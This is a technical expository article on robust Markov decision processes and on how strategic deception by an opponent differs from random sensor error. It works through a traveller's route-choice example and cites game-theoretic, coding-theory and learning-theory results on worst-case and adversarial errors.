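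Keeping the link between states avoids this error but creates other problems. Grand-Clément shows that if the agent knows which state it will start in, one policy can be best whichever state that is, provided it remembers where it began. But if the starting state is random, there may be no policy that is best for all starting probabilities. Those probabilities affect which value of a shared unknown is least favourable, and therefore which action is best in a given state. The worst-case value of a single fixed policy can also be very hard to compute. One proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from Goh and coauthors, uses a token that moves between towns along one-way roads, with a reward each time it comes home. The agent has no choices to make. The uncertainty set contains every way of moving along the roads in which the probabilities of entering each town add up to 1, as do those of leaving it.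 The worst case delays each return for as long as possible, and the delay is longest when the token visits every town once before coming home. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether such a tour exists and has no known efficient general algorithm.

So rectangularity is hard to give up. Grand-Clément proves that the robust equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting probabilities and discount factors only if the set of models, together with all their mixtures, is s-rectangular. Planners can handle some linked sets with other methods, but this equation does not work for them in general.

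### Why a robust policy may toss a coin

With a known model, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. When the model is uncertain, choosing at random can give a better worst case than any deterministic policy. Suppose the detour is closed, there is no report, and *p* again lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Always going left has a worst-case payoff of −0.4, when *p* is 0.7, and always going right has the same worst case, when *p* is 0.3. A traveller who tosses a fair coin gets 0 on average whatever *p* is, because any change in *p* that makes one road worse makes the other better by the same amount.

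The coin helps because the set links the two roads' chances of being blocked. An (s, a)-rectangular set would allow each road to be blocked with probability 0.7, even though the landslide blocks exactly one of them. Against that set, the coin's worst case is also −0.4, so it gains nothing. An (s, a)-rectangular problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but an s-rectangular one may have only random optimal policies. Ho and colleagues add that s-rectangular sets typically lead to better-performing policies because these sets rule out some impossible combinations.

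The best policy does not always choose each action with equal probability. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, it has to choose the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. He also shows that a policy needs to mix at most one more action in a state than there are independent unknowns there. The fork has one unknown, so two actions are enough.

All this assumes that the worst case may depend on the policy's probabilities but not on the action the policy happens to draw. If *p* could change after the coin landed, tossing it would be useless. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption, which is the usual convention.

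### Other ways to treat an unknown model

Robust planning uses only the limits of the uncertainty set. *Distributionally robust* methods also use partial knowledge of how likely the models inside it are. In Ho and colleagues' description, the transition probabilities are themselves random, and the planner only partly knows the distribution they come from. Suppose the sensor's accuracy changes with the weather between 0.6 and 0.9, and the traveller knows only that it averages at least 0.7. The payoff rises in a straight line with accuracy, so the worst distribution that fits this knowledge gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. This is better than the detour, so the traveller follows the report. (Usage varies, and some authors apply the same name to robust MDPs whose set surrounds an estimated distribution.)

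A Bayesian traveller goes further and assigns a probability to every possible accuracy. If all accuracies from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the 25 reports, the average accuracy after seeing them is 21/27, or about 0.78, and following the report yields about 0.56 on average. In a longer problem, the unknown accuracy can be part of the unseen state of a POMDP, and the agent learns about it over time. Suppose the accuracy is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the traveller makes the trip every day and hears each evening which road was blocked. At first, following the report yields 0.5 on average. Once the record makes clear which accuracy is correct, the traveller can follow a good sensor for 0.8 or take the detour if the sensor is poor, which raises the average to 0.55. The drawback is that the result depends on the initial probabilities, which a short record may not correct.

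Robust planning can also allow for learning. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two possible models. In one, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad state, and in the other the results are reversed. If the model stays fixed, the best plan is to choose the first round's action by tossing a coin, then repeat that action if it worked or switch if it didn't. But if the model may change between rounds, the first result doesn't help predict the second, so the best worst-case plan is to toss the coin every time.

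Engineers who train robots in simulation often use domain randomization. They vary the simulated world between runs, for example by changing the friction, the lighting or the sensor's error rate, and train one policy on all the versions. A designer who drew the sensor's accuracy evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 would get a policy that follows the report, because the average accuracy is 0.75 and the average payoff from following it is 0.5. Although the range resembles an uncertainty set, this training maximizes the average payoff over the range rather than the minimum, so it gives no guarantee for the worst world. It is closer to Bayesian planning, with the designer's choice of worlds as the initial probabilities. A policy with a memory may also learn to recognise which kind of world it is in.

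The best-known case for using the minimum comes from economics. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule that fits both. A person has a set of probability distributions and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3, the bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize and the bet on black is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3.

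Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Under one of these axioms, a person who is indifferent between two uncertain prospects considers a mixture of them at least as good as either. The coin at the fork is such a mixture. The theorem shows that a coherent person could choose by the worst case, but it does not specify which distributions a designer should put in the set. In the theory, the set describes the person's preferences, whereas in a robust MDP the designer has to construct it from data.

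### The charge of excessive caution

Critics of robust policies usually object that the world is rarely as hostile as the calculation assumes. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. Similarly, a traveller who plans for the worst case and takes the detour gives up 0.3 per trip if the best estimate is right, and gains 0.1 if the sensor is as bad as the interval allows. Few people would accept that trade for an ordinary errand. It looks more sensible if a single failure would ruin the traveller, though in that case the payoff of −1 probably understates the loss.

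One response is to collect more data. If the traveller had checked 100 reports and found 80 correct, the interval would start at about 0.71. The expected reward for following the report would then be at least 0.42, so the robust policy would follow it too. Another response is to remove impossible combinations from the set, as with the two roads that cannot both be blocked.

A cautious planner can also look for better options. Suppose the traveller can wait for a second report, follow the reports if they agree, and take the detour if they don't. If the accuracy is 0.6, both reports are right with probability 0.36, both are wrong with probability 0.16, and they disagree with probability 0.48. The plan's expected payoff is then 0.36 − 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.344, before subtracting any loss from waiting. This is its worst case, since the payoff rises with accuracy. Even the most cautious traveller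 should therefore prefer the plan to the detour if the loss from waiting is less than 0.044. At the best estimate of accuracy, 0.8, the expected payoff before that loss is 0.696, which is higher than for following a single report.

Abate and colleagues propose a way to choose between policies that have the same worst-case value. One policy *strictly dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy strictly dominates it. In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The second action is better unless ξ is 0, in which case neither action ever succeeds. Every policy therefore has a worst-case value of 0, so ordinary robust planning does not favor the second action. Abate and colleagues prove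 that there is always a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, and their algorithm finds one with little extra computation.

The best-effort criterion is a clear improvement because it doesn't lower the worst-case value, but it only breaks ties. If the detour were worth 0.2, it would have the same worst-case value as following the report, and the criterion would favour the report. At 0.3 there is no tie, so the best-effort robust policy still takes the detour. Someone who thinks this is too cautious has to change the set or give up the worst-case rule.

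### Checking strategies for several agents

Uncertain probabilities are harder to handle when other agents are also making choices. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) study how to check whether a group of agents can reach a goal with a stated probability, whatever the other agents do. They allow for transition probabilities that differ somewhat from the estimates and for agents that see only part of the state.

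In the main example, two companies share a river, and at every step each either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. When the water quality is normal, it becomes high if both treat, and high or low with probability 0.5 each if only one does. Either company can therefore guarantee a probability of at least 0.5 of high quality at the next step by treating its wastewater, even if the other discharges. But if every probability may be off by 0.05, the chance may be only 0.45, and the guarantee fails. The two companies together can still guarantee 0.95. Whether a guarantee meets an exact threshold such as 0.5 can thus depend on an estimate being exactly right.

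In a second version of the river example, assuming rectangularity would make the worst case look worse than it is. A single unknown *x*, between 0 and 0.25, affects two probabilities. When only one company treats its water, normal quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + *x*, and high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − *x*. The chance that the quality is high after two steps is the product of these, which is never below 0.375. Rectangularity would let the two probabilities vary separately over the same ranges, which would lower the worst case to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

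If the agents can have unlimited memory, no algorithm can solve this checking problem in general, so Berthon and colleagues consider strategies with a fixed amount of memory. They show that the problem is in the class Σ₂ᴾ when each probability may vary within a fixed margin and the group's strategies are deterministic. Roughly, this means one could solve it by guessing a strategy and checking the guess with a solver for NP problems. Allowing any number of linked unknowns raises their upper bound to a much harder class. These results limit how hard the problem can be but do not provide a practical tool, and Berthon and colleagues judge it too early to implement techniques from single-agent robust MDPs in multi-agent systems.

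The framework treats other agents and uncertain probabilities separately. In one security example, the claim is that an attacker has no strategy for gaining unauthorized access with probability 0.2 or more. The attacker is an agent in the model, with its own actions and observations. The check is whether the claim remains true when the probabilities of a successful attack or of detection change.

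### The "adversary" in the formulas

Texts on robust MDPs often describe an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities, which is a way of calculating the worst case. To evaluate a policy, Grand-Clément constructs a second decision problem in which the "actions" are the transition functions in the set and the reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. Solving this problem with ordinary planning methods gives the policy's worst case. In the drone example, the adversary stands for the wind. Its only objective is the reversed reward, and it sends no messages.

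Grand-Clément proves that if the set of models is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, the worst fixed model does as much damage as a worst case that can change at every step. Without rectangularity, a changing model can do more damage. For example, suppose there are two states and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model always sends it to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the set contains these two and all their mixtures. The agent earns something under any fixed model, but nothing when the two pure models alternate. Adversaries that alter what the agent observes are a separate problem, because here the agent always sees the true state.

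The designer also limits the adversary by choosing the set of models it can pick from. If the hillside sensor's accuracy were really 0.4, following its reports would yield −0.2, well below the supposed worst case of 0.2. A robust policy's guarantee therefore depends on the set containing the true model. If the procedure for choosing the set captures the true model 95% of the time, the policy's value is at least the calculated worst case with probability 95% or more. The traveller's interval of 0.6 to 0.9 has this kind of guarantee only if the 25 old reports and the new one come from the same process. A sensor can meet this condition, but a tow-truck owner could send 25 honest reports to make the next lie more profitable.

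## What changes when another agent chooses the false information

At the fork, the hillside sensor's reports follow a fixed distribution, *O*(o | s), which gives the probability of each report o in each state s. The tow-truck owner's reports come from a strategy, which can take much more into account:

σ(o | s, b, π, k)

Here b is the traveller's belief, π is the traveller's policy, and k is the stake, the amount the traveller will win or lose on this trip. As long as b, π and k stay the same, σ is also just a list of probabilities for each state, and the owner looks like a sensor with a particular error rate. Unlike a sensor, the owner can change σ when the traveller's policy or the stake changes.

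In *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, McEneaney and Singh (2007) built this contrast into a planning model where the probability of an observation depends on the state, the agent's own action and the opponent's action. Removing the opponent's action gives the observation function of an ordinary POMDP.

Updating a belief also becomes harder. To apply Bayes' rule, the traveller needs the probability of the report in each state. That probability is now σ, which the owner chooses by anticipating what the traveller will do with the report. An error rate from a data sheet is therefore no longer enough, and the traveller has to look for an equilibrium between the two sides' policies.

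The extra terms in σ allow patterns of error that a fixed distribution rules out. The owner can lie on the trips where a lie does the most damage, keep several lies consistent with one another, change them when the traveller adopts a defence, and tell the truth whenever lying brings no benefit.

### Repeated reports from one source

Suppose a single source sends every report. With probability 0.8, the source is honest and always tells the truth. Otherwise, it is an opponent who gains whatever the traveller loses. Both kinds of source know which road is blocked, but the traveller can't tell which kind is sending the reports.

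If the opponent always lies, a single report is correct with probability 0.8. A report that the left road is blocked therefore raises *b* to 0.8, and following it has an expected payoff of 0.6, the same as with the sensor. The opponent can't do better than always lying, since telling the truth would only help a traveller who follows the report.

Asking again helps the traveller when the reports come from the sensor, but not when they come from a source that may be an opponent. Three reports from the sensor raise the expected payoff to 0.792, and nine raise it to about 0.96, because independent errors rarely form a majority. An honest source gives the same answer every time, and so does the opponent, because a change of story would reveal the lie. The reports are therefore all correct with probability 0.8 or all false with probability 0.2, and the payoff stays at 0.6 however many reports the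 traveller gets.

A traveller who treats this source as a sensor makes two mistakes. The first is buying reports that have no value. Under the earlier plan of asking for a second report and driving if the first two agree, the traveller always buys exactly one extra report. The second is overconfidence. After three matching reports, the sensor formula gives a belief of 98.5% and an expected payoff of 0.97, so the traveller would turn down a safe detour worth 0.7 to follow reports that are actually worth 0.6.

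Asking different people helps only if at least one of them is outside the opponent's control. If the owner's cousin just repeats the owner's story, you learn no more than you would by asking the owner again.

### When the traveller stops following the reports

Now suppose only one source in five is honest and opponents always lie, so reports are correct 20% of the time. A sensor with this accuracy would be as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, because the traveller could do the opposite of what it indicated, for an average payoff of 0.6. But if the traveller reverses reports from these sources, the opponents can start telling the truth. Every report is then correct, and the traveller takes the blocked road on every trip, for a payoff of −1.

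The opponent's best strategy is a mixture of truth and lies. Let *h* be the probability that the source is honest, and let the opponent lie with probability ℓ. A report is then false with probability (1 − *h*)ℓ. The opponent makes this equal to 1/2 by choosing

ℓ = 1 ÷ (2(1 − *h*))

which is 5/8 when *h* is 0.2. The report now leaves *b* at 1/2. The traveller can do no better than toss a coin, which pays 0 on average, and against a coin toss the opponent does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

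A sensor with known accuracy *q* is therefore worth |2*q* − 1| to the traveller, but a source with honest share *h* is worth 2*h* − 1 if *h* is above 1/2, and nothing otherwise. A very inaccurate sensor is valuable because its errors are predictable, but an opponent won't stay predictable once the traveller begins to exploit its predictability.

This kind of mixing also appears in richer models, such as that of Vaccari (2023), where senders can misreport at a cost. In the model's "adversarial" equilibria, senders report the truth with some probability and misreport otherwise. These equilibria pass standard robustness tests that eliminate the ones where nobody randomizes.

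When *h* is below 1/2, the opponent gains nothing by speaking, since the traveller would get the same 0 without any report. Lying helps the opponent only if honest sources are common enough to make reports worth following, or if the traveller doesn't work this out. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* examines the second case, starting from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy on D-Day. In its model, sending a message doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, and messages arrive without noise. Some players are fully rational and others may not be. In many cases, the rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves. The damage a lie does can depend on how its target reasons, whereas static garbles a message the same way whoever is listening.

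### Lies where the stakes are high

So far every trip has had the same stake. Suppose instead that the traveller makes ten trips, eight with a stake of 1 and two with a stake of 10, so the stakes add up to 28. The traveller follows every report, gaining the stake if the report is correct and losing it if the report is false. With a sensor that has independent errors and 80% accuracy, the traveller gains 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 on average. With an owner who tells the truth on the eight small trips and lies on the two large ones, the traveller's result is 8 − 20 = −12.

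Both sources are wrong on two trips in ten on average, so counting their errors would not distinguish them. The sensor could produce the owner's exact pattern by chance, but the probability is only about 0.7%.

The order of the trips can make matters worse. If the eight small trips come first, the traveller sees eight correct reports in a row. A traveller who started out thinking all accuracies equally likely would then estimate the source's accuracy at 9/10, so their confidence would be highest just before the first large lie.

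An owner has a particularly strong reason to wait for a large stake before lying if the traveller will stop believing them after one lie. Suppose each trip has a stake of 10 with probability 0.2 and a stake of 1 otherwise, the owner's gain from a lie equals the stake, and the owner values a gain on the next trip at 0.9 times the same gain now. The value *V* of planning to wait for a large stake satisfies *V* = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × *V*, so *V* is about 7.1. On a small trip, lying gains the owner 1, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 7.1, or about 6.4, so the owner tells the truth.

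In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) analysed when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code, given that using it risks exposing it. In his model, the best rule is to hold the resource back until the stakes pass a threshold. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They found that the threshold rises as the stakes become more uneven, while an attacker who faces constant stakes should strike at once. Sobel (1985) adds in *A Theory of Credibility* that a source whose motives are uncertain may build trust by providing accurate and valuable information, then find it worthwhile to exploit that trust.

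Two of Axelrod's conclusions would make little sense for random error. He suggests that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for deception, although better instruments normally reduce random error. He also notes that the parties to a treaty can sometimes divide it into stages with similar stakes, so that surprise is never especially profitable for either side. The traveller could do the same by splitting each large load into ten small ones. The total stake would still be 28, but two lies would reduce the total payoff to 24 instead of −12. If the errors came from the sensor, splitting the loads would make the payoff less variable but leave its average at 16.8.

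Incentives also determine which statements to doubt. The shopkeeper wants customers to take the right-hand road past the shop, so a lying shopkeeper says that the left road is blocked, whichever road is actually blocked. If the shopkeeper says that the right road is blocked, the traveller can be sure this is true, because a liar would have no reason to say it. A sensor with a single error rate is wrong equally often whichever road is blocked, so the traveller has no such reason to trust one of its reports more than the other.

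### Decoys and stealth

McEneaney and Singh tested what happens when a planner ignores the difference between random errors and deception. In their simulated game, Red has four ground vehicles, which may approach along different routes, and tries to get at least one real vehicle to a valuable Blue site before time runs out. Blue has two unmanned aircraft that can destroy the vehicles, and Red can't shoot back. An aircraft needs at least two time steps to switch routes, so Blue is at a disadvantage if it guards the wrong one. Red sees everything, while Blue relies on observations that contain random errors. Red can also make vehicles harder to see on one route and use decoys to make its force look larger on the other. At the end, Blue loses 1 point for each surviving Red vehicle and 20 points if it has lost the site.

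McEneaney and Singh compared three ways for Blue to choose its moves. In the simplest, Blue finds the most likely state and acts as if it were certain. Blue forms its beliefs using Bayes' rule and a model in which Red acts randomly. Someone who thought of deception as another source of noise would play this way.

The risk-averse controller also acts as if one state were certain, but it gives more weight to states that would be costly for Blue. It picks the state i with the highest value of

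log q(i) + κ*V*(i)

where q(i) is the probability of the state, *V*(i) is Blue's expected cost from there on, and κ sets the degree of caution. With κ at 0, this is the simplest controller again. As κ grows, the controller comes to assume the worst possible state whatever it observes. For example, suppose Blue thinks an attack on the left is four times as likely as one on the right, but an attack on the right would cost 3 points more. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the controller prepares for the right-hand attack if κ is greater than 1.39/3, or about 0.46.

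The third controller, which McEneaney and Singh call deception-robust, treats the problem as a game. It keeps many beliefs instead of one. For each sequence of actions Red might have taken, it calculates what Blue would believe if Blue knew about those actions, along with a score that reflects how much Red would have given up to create that belief. Blue then chooses the move with the best worst case over all these beliefs. The calculation assumes Red will play as well as possible from then on, knowing both the true state and Blue's belief.

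McEneaney and Singh varied κ from 0 to 10 and ran 8,000 simulations for each point on their graph. The risk-averse controller did best with κ between 0.5 and 0.6. Above that range, its average cost rose, then levelled off at the same cost as ignoring all observations. At large values of κ, it did worse than the simplest controller. The deception-robust controller had a lower cost than the risk-averse one did at any value of κ.

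The result for large κ is probably the most useful. Too much caution can do harm even against a liar, because a Blue player who always prepares for the worst state ignores the true information that its observations still contain. Moderate caution helped, but the best amount depends on the problem, and someone facing a new opponent would not have thousands of trial runs to find it.

These results come from one small game, and McEneaney and Singh do not describe how Red chose its moves in the simulations. A Red player that adapted to each controller might have changed the size of the gaps. The deception-robust method also takes far more computation. In the worst case, each step multiplies the number of beliefs to track by the number of actions open to Red, so four actions could produce about a million beliefs after ten steps. McEneaney and Singh concede that the risk-averse method may be the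 better choice for large problems. Their proof that the third controller is optimal also requires an assumption about the order of the two sides' choices that is hard to check in a given problem.

### Changing what an inquiry returns

Red's decoys change what Blue sees without changing the attacking force, whereas moving a tank changes the state itself. This distinction is easy to miss in a table of observation probabilities. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) bases a planning model on it. The model starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables influence which others, and gives agents three kinds of action. An investigation reveals a variable's value, an intervention changes it, and misinformation leaves it alone but makes another agent's later investigation return a value the deceiver has chosen.

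At the fork, a traveller who walks up the road to look is investigating, and a crew that clears the landslide is intervening. An owner who moves the "road closed" sign is spreading misinformation to anyone who relies on it. Fritzen and colleagues use the party game Mafia, in which a hidden team tries to eliminate the other players. One player, the Detective, can learn who belongs to that team. Claiming to be the Detective doesn't make a player the Detective, but it may persuade others not to vote them out. An agent that has learned only that confident claimants in past games were often Detectives could be fooled by a false claim. An agent with the causal model can instead consider which roles would give a player a reason to make the claim. These may include innocent roles, since an innocent player might falsely claim to be the Detective to protect the real one.

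To choose an action, the planner searches a tree of possible sequences of investigations, interventions and lies by all the agents. It keeps a separate record for each agent of what that agent has learned and done, how much time it has left and which actions it can still take. Fritzen and colleagues assume that the opponents pursue their own goals, which may conflict with the planner's on only some points.

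When another agent can plant false information, the order of moves matters. A planner that treated false readings as random errors, like those from a noisy sensor, would have no reason to act first. In one small example, neither agent can change a certain variable, but its value affects what they should do elsewhere. An agent's best opening move may be to investigate the variable before the other agent can plant a false value, or to plant one first.

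Fritzen and colleagues present this as a preliminary framework and report no experiments. The search tree grows exponentially with the number of actions and agents, and they acknowledge that even writing down the full rules of Mafia in this form would be complicated. They think the method is more likely to help with broad choices, such as whether to bluff, than with individual moves. The model describes precisely what a lie changes, but there is no evidence yet that agents using it are harder to deceive.

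### Is a liar just a sensor with an unknown error rate?

Someone used to noisy data might object that deception doesn't require a new theory, because every source is sometimes wrong and the agent can estimate how often and use Bayes' rule.

This is correct if the deceiver's strategy is fixed and known. In the example with an honest share of 0.8, Bayes' rule gave the right belief from a single report. It also does so for repeated reports if the state includes whether the source is honest, just as a planner can include fog in the state. Some deception is fixed. A forger who printed false maps last year can't revise them when the traveller changes plans, so their errors can be studied like any other systematic error.

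The objection fails when the deceiver can still react, because an error rate then describes the source only under the conditions in which someone measured it. The measured rate on the eight small trips was 0, which was useless for predicting lies on the two large ones. A separate rate for large stakes would be better, but estimating it requires data from large trips, where each lie loses the traveller 10. And if the traveller starts to distrust reports at a stake of 10, the owner can start lying at a stake of 5.

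The traveller who reverses the reports of a source that has been right 20% of the time makes a similar mistake. Based on that record, the traveller expects a payoff of 0.6, but the actual payoff may be −1. To predict it correctly, the traveller must model how the opponent will respond instead of treating the errors as noise.

### Does worst-case planning already cover lying?

The robust methods of the previous section suggest a stronger objection. If a policy guarantees a result over a whole uncertainty set, it shouldn't matter whether nature or a liar picks the worst member. This holds at the fork. Suppose the set contains every strategy open to an opponent when the honest share is *h*. The policy with the best worst case follows the report when *h* is above 1/2 and tosses a coin when it is below. The equilibrium requires the same policy because the opponent gains exactly what the traveller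 loses.

However, an owner can choose which trips to lie about, and a range of error rates doesn't account for that choice. Suppose the traveller relies on the earlier interval of 0.6 to 0.9 and plans for 0.6 on every trip. The worst-case expected total over the ten trips is then 0.2 × 28 = 5.6. An owner who lies only on the two large trips has an overall accuracy of 0.8, well inside the interval, yet leaves the traveller with −12.

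The traveller could enlarge the set to allow a lie on any trip. No report is then worth following, and the best policy is to take the detour every time. If the detour is worth 0.3 per unit of stake, this yields 8.4, half of what the traveller would have earned by following an ordinary 80% sensor. If the traveller knows that the source can lie at most twice in ten trips, following reports on the small trips and taking the detour on the large ones guarantees at least 10. Two lies on small trips leave 6 − 2 = 4, and the detours add 6. How much the agent must give up for safety therefore depends on what it knows about the liar's limits.

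Planning for the ordinary worst case can be a mistake even when the limits of the deception are known. *Deception in Networks of Mobile Sensing Agents* (Lisý, Zivan and colleagues, 2010) studies a sensor that can watch only one of several targets. An adversary uses camouflage and decoys to change how important each target looks, within known bounds. If the sensor maximizes the worst-case importance of the target it watches, the worst case is always that every target is as unimportant as the bounds allow. Lisý and colleagues call this optimization trivial because it describes an unlucky situation and has little to do with clever manipulation.

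The revised criterion instead compares the sensor's result with what it would get by choosing a target at random. Suppose two targets appear to have importance 6 and 5, and the adversary may have raised or lowered each by up to 2. The ordinary worst-case rule picks the first target, whose true importance is at least 4, over the second, whose true importance could be 3. But if the adversary has disguised true values of 4 and 7, the sensor gets 4, which is less than the 5.5 it would average by choosing at random. Under the revised criterion, the best policy here is choosing each target with equal probability. With more targets or tighter bounds on the manipulation, the sensor can often favour the targets that look important while keeping enough randomness to limit the harm from manipulation.

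This protection also has a drawback when there is little or no deception. If the apparent values of 6 and 5 contained only small random errors, tossing a coin between them would waste useful information. Lisý and colleagues report that a naive method can do very well when the adversary has very limited powers or doesn't use them. The advantage of their method for teams of sensors was clearer when the adversary had more freedom to deceive.

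Planning for the worst also ignores what the liar wants. Suppose the source at the fork is honest with probability 0.3 and is otherwise the shopkeeper, who always says that the left road is blocked. A traveller who assumes the liar is a total enemy ignores the report and takes the detour, for a payoff of 0.3. A traveller who understands the shopkeeper's motive takes the detour only when told that the left road is blocked. The report that the left road is open comes 15% of the time and is always true, so the traveller can then take that road for a certain payoff of 1. This raises the average payoff to 0.405, and the shopkeeper can't bring in more customers by changing the report.

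## How much harm a deceiver can do compared with random error

At the fork, an owner who lied on the two largest trips left the traveller with −12, while a sensor that erred equally often left an average gain of 16.8. That example used convenient numbers, but researchers in several fields have made the same comparison for real methods. They limit the amount of false information, then calculate or measure the harm it does when it is placed at random and when an opponent places it. The extra harm an opponent can do ranges from none to making the method fail completely, depending mostly on what the opponent knows and which errors it can choose.

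### Sending a message through interference

A sender can convert a message into a longer string of bits, called the codeword, so that the receiver can recover the message even if some bits flip from 0 to 1 or back. The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits it carries per transmitted bit. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) describes two models of error. In Claude Shannon's 1948 model, bits flip at random. Richard Hamming's 1950 model limits only the number of flips, and the code has to withstand every pattern within that limit, including the one an opponent would pick after reading the codeword.

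If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the highest reliable rate is 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With *p* = 1/4, this rate is about 0.19, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry a message of nearly 190 bits. An opponent who can choose which quarter of the bits to flip can reduce this rate to zero.

The opponent does this by leaving the receiver halfway between two codewords. If two codewords differ in 500 places out of 1,000, the right 250 flips turn either of them into the same string, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender used. To withstand every choice of 250 flips, all the codewords would have to differ from each other in at least 501 places. The Plotkin bound rules this out for any large set of codewords, and *On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014) includes a short proof. Suppose the codewords are listed in a table,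 one per row, and two rows are picked at random. In any column, the two entries differ with probability at most 1/2, a maximum reached when half the entries are 1s. The two rows therefore differ in at most 500 places on average. This average includes picking the same row twice, which counts as a difference of 0, so distinct codewords in a small set can average slightly more than 500 differences. In a large set, repeated picks are too rare to raise that average to 501. The formula in *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) gives a limit of 501 codewords here, enough for a message of just under 9 bits.

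*Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) shows that no code has a positive rate above *p* = 1/4, even if the opponent can't see the whole codeword first and must decide whether to flip each bit by looking at that bit alone. The opponent can pick a decoy codeword in advance and, wherever the transmitted bit differs from the decoy's, flip it with probability 1/2.

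The best possible rates for two levels of error are:

| Who places the errors | 10% of bits flipped | 25% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| An opponent who reads the codeword | between 0.28 and 0.46 | 0 |
| An opponent, when sender and receiver share a secret | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| An opponent, when the receiver may return a short list of messages | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Nobody knows the exact highest achievable rate against an informed opponent at 10%. The 0.28 figure comes from a 1950s construction. Alrabiah and Guruswami lowered the upper limit for the first time since 1977. Their proof uses Shannon's model. A code whose codewords are far enough apart to withstand an opponent must also work over many random channels, so the capacity of any such channel limits the code's rate.

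A secret shared by the sender and receiver removes the opponent's advantage completely. Guruswami and Smith describe a method from earlier work in which the sender encodes the message with an ordinary code for random errors, shuffles the bits into a secret order, and then flips each bit where a secret random string has a 1. The receiver reverses both the flips and the shuffle. To the opponent, the transmission looks like a series of coin tosses, with no clue to the message or to where each bit belongs in the codeword. The opponent can still choose which bits to flip, but once the receiver restores the original order, those flips land in random places, so the code can correct them as random errors.

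This suggests that the opponent's power comes from knowing what it is corrupting. *Channel Capacity for Adversaries with Computationally Bounded Observations* (2022) supports this, finding that an opponent who learns fewer than 1 − *H*(*p*) bits of information per transmitted bit can do no better than flip bits at random. An opponent who can flip 10% of the bits could therefore read any half of the codeword it chose and gain nothing from it. *Sufficiently Myopic Adversaries are Blind* (2016) has a similar result for an opponent who sees every bit, but through interference that flips more of them than the opponent can.

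Clean feedback, which tells the sender exactly what the receiver got, also helps. It raises the share of flipped bits at which communication becomes impossible from 1/4 to 1/3, according to *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025). With this feedback, an opponent who flips less than about 19% of the bits does no more harm than random errors at the same rate.

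The zero in the table also depends on the receiver having to give a single answer. If an opponent leaves the received string halfway between two codewords, the receiver can still narrow the message down to a few candidates. If the sender digitally signs each message before encoding it, the receiver can then discard any candidate that lacks a valid signature. The opponent's success at 25% therefore disappears when the receiver has another way to recognise the true message.

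### Learning from false examples

Machine-learning theory has a similar pair of results for false training data. Suppose the weather determines which road the landslide blocks, and the traveller tries to learn the rule from a logbook. Each entry gives one day's weather and names a road. One day in ten is foggy, and the traveller wants a rule that is wrong on fewer than 10% of days.

In Angluin and Laird's 1988 model of random errors, each entry independently names the wrong road with probability η, whatever the weather. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that many efficient learning algorithms have versions that reach any desired accuracy provided η stays some distance below 1/2. On average, the correct rule agrees with a share 1 − η of the entries, while a rule that is wrong on a share *e* of days agrees with 1 − η − *e*(1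 − 2η), which is always less. If η is 0.4, the correct rule agrees with 60% of entries, and a rule that gets only the foggy days wrong agrees with 58%. The traveller can detect this small difference with a long enough logbook.

In 1993, Kearns and Li analysed a harsher model called *malicious noise*. Chance still picks which entries go wrong, but an opponent can replace those entries with anything. Suppose the logbook has 110 entries and the opponent controls 10. Of the 100 genuine ones, about 10 come from foggy days, and they name the left road. The opponent makes its 10 entries say that the right road was correct on foggy days. The logbook would look the same if the right road were correct in fog and the opponent had forged the entries for the left. Whichever road the traveller chooses for foggy days will be wrong in one of these two cases, and so wrong on 10% of all days.

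An opponent's share of 10/110, or about 9%, is therefore enough to make the target unattainable. In general, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η), so for a target error of ε, the opponent's share η must be below ε/(1 + ε). A traveller who tosses a coin on foggy days would be wrong on only 5% of days in either case. Blanc and colleagues confirm that randomized rules can achieve a lower error than the limit for deterministic rules.

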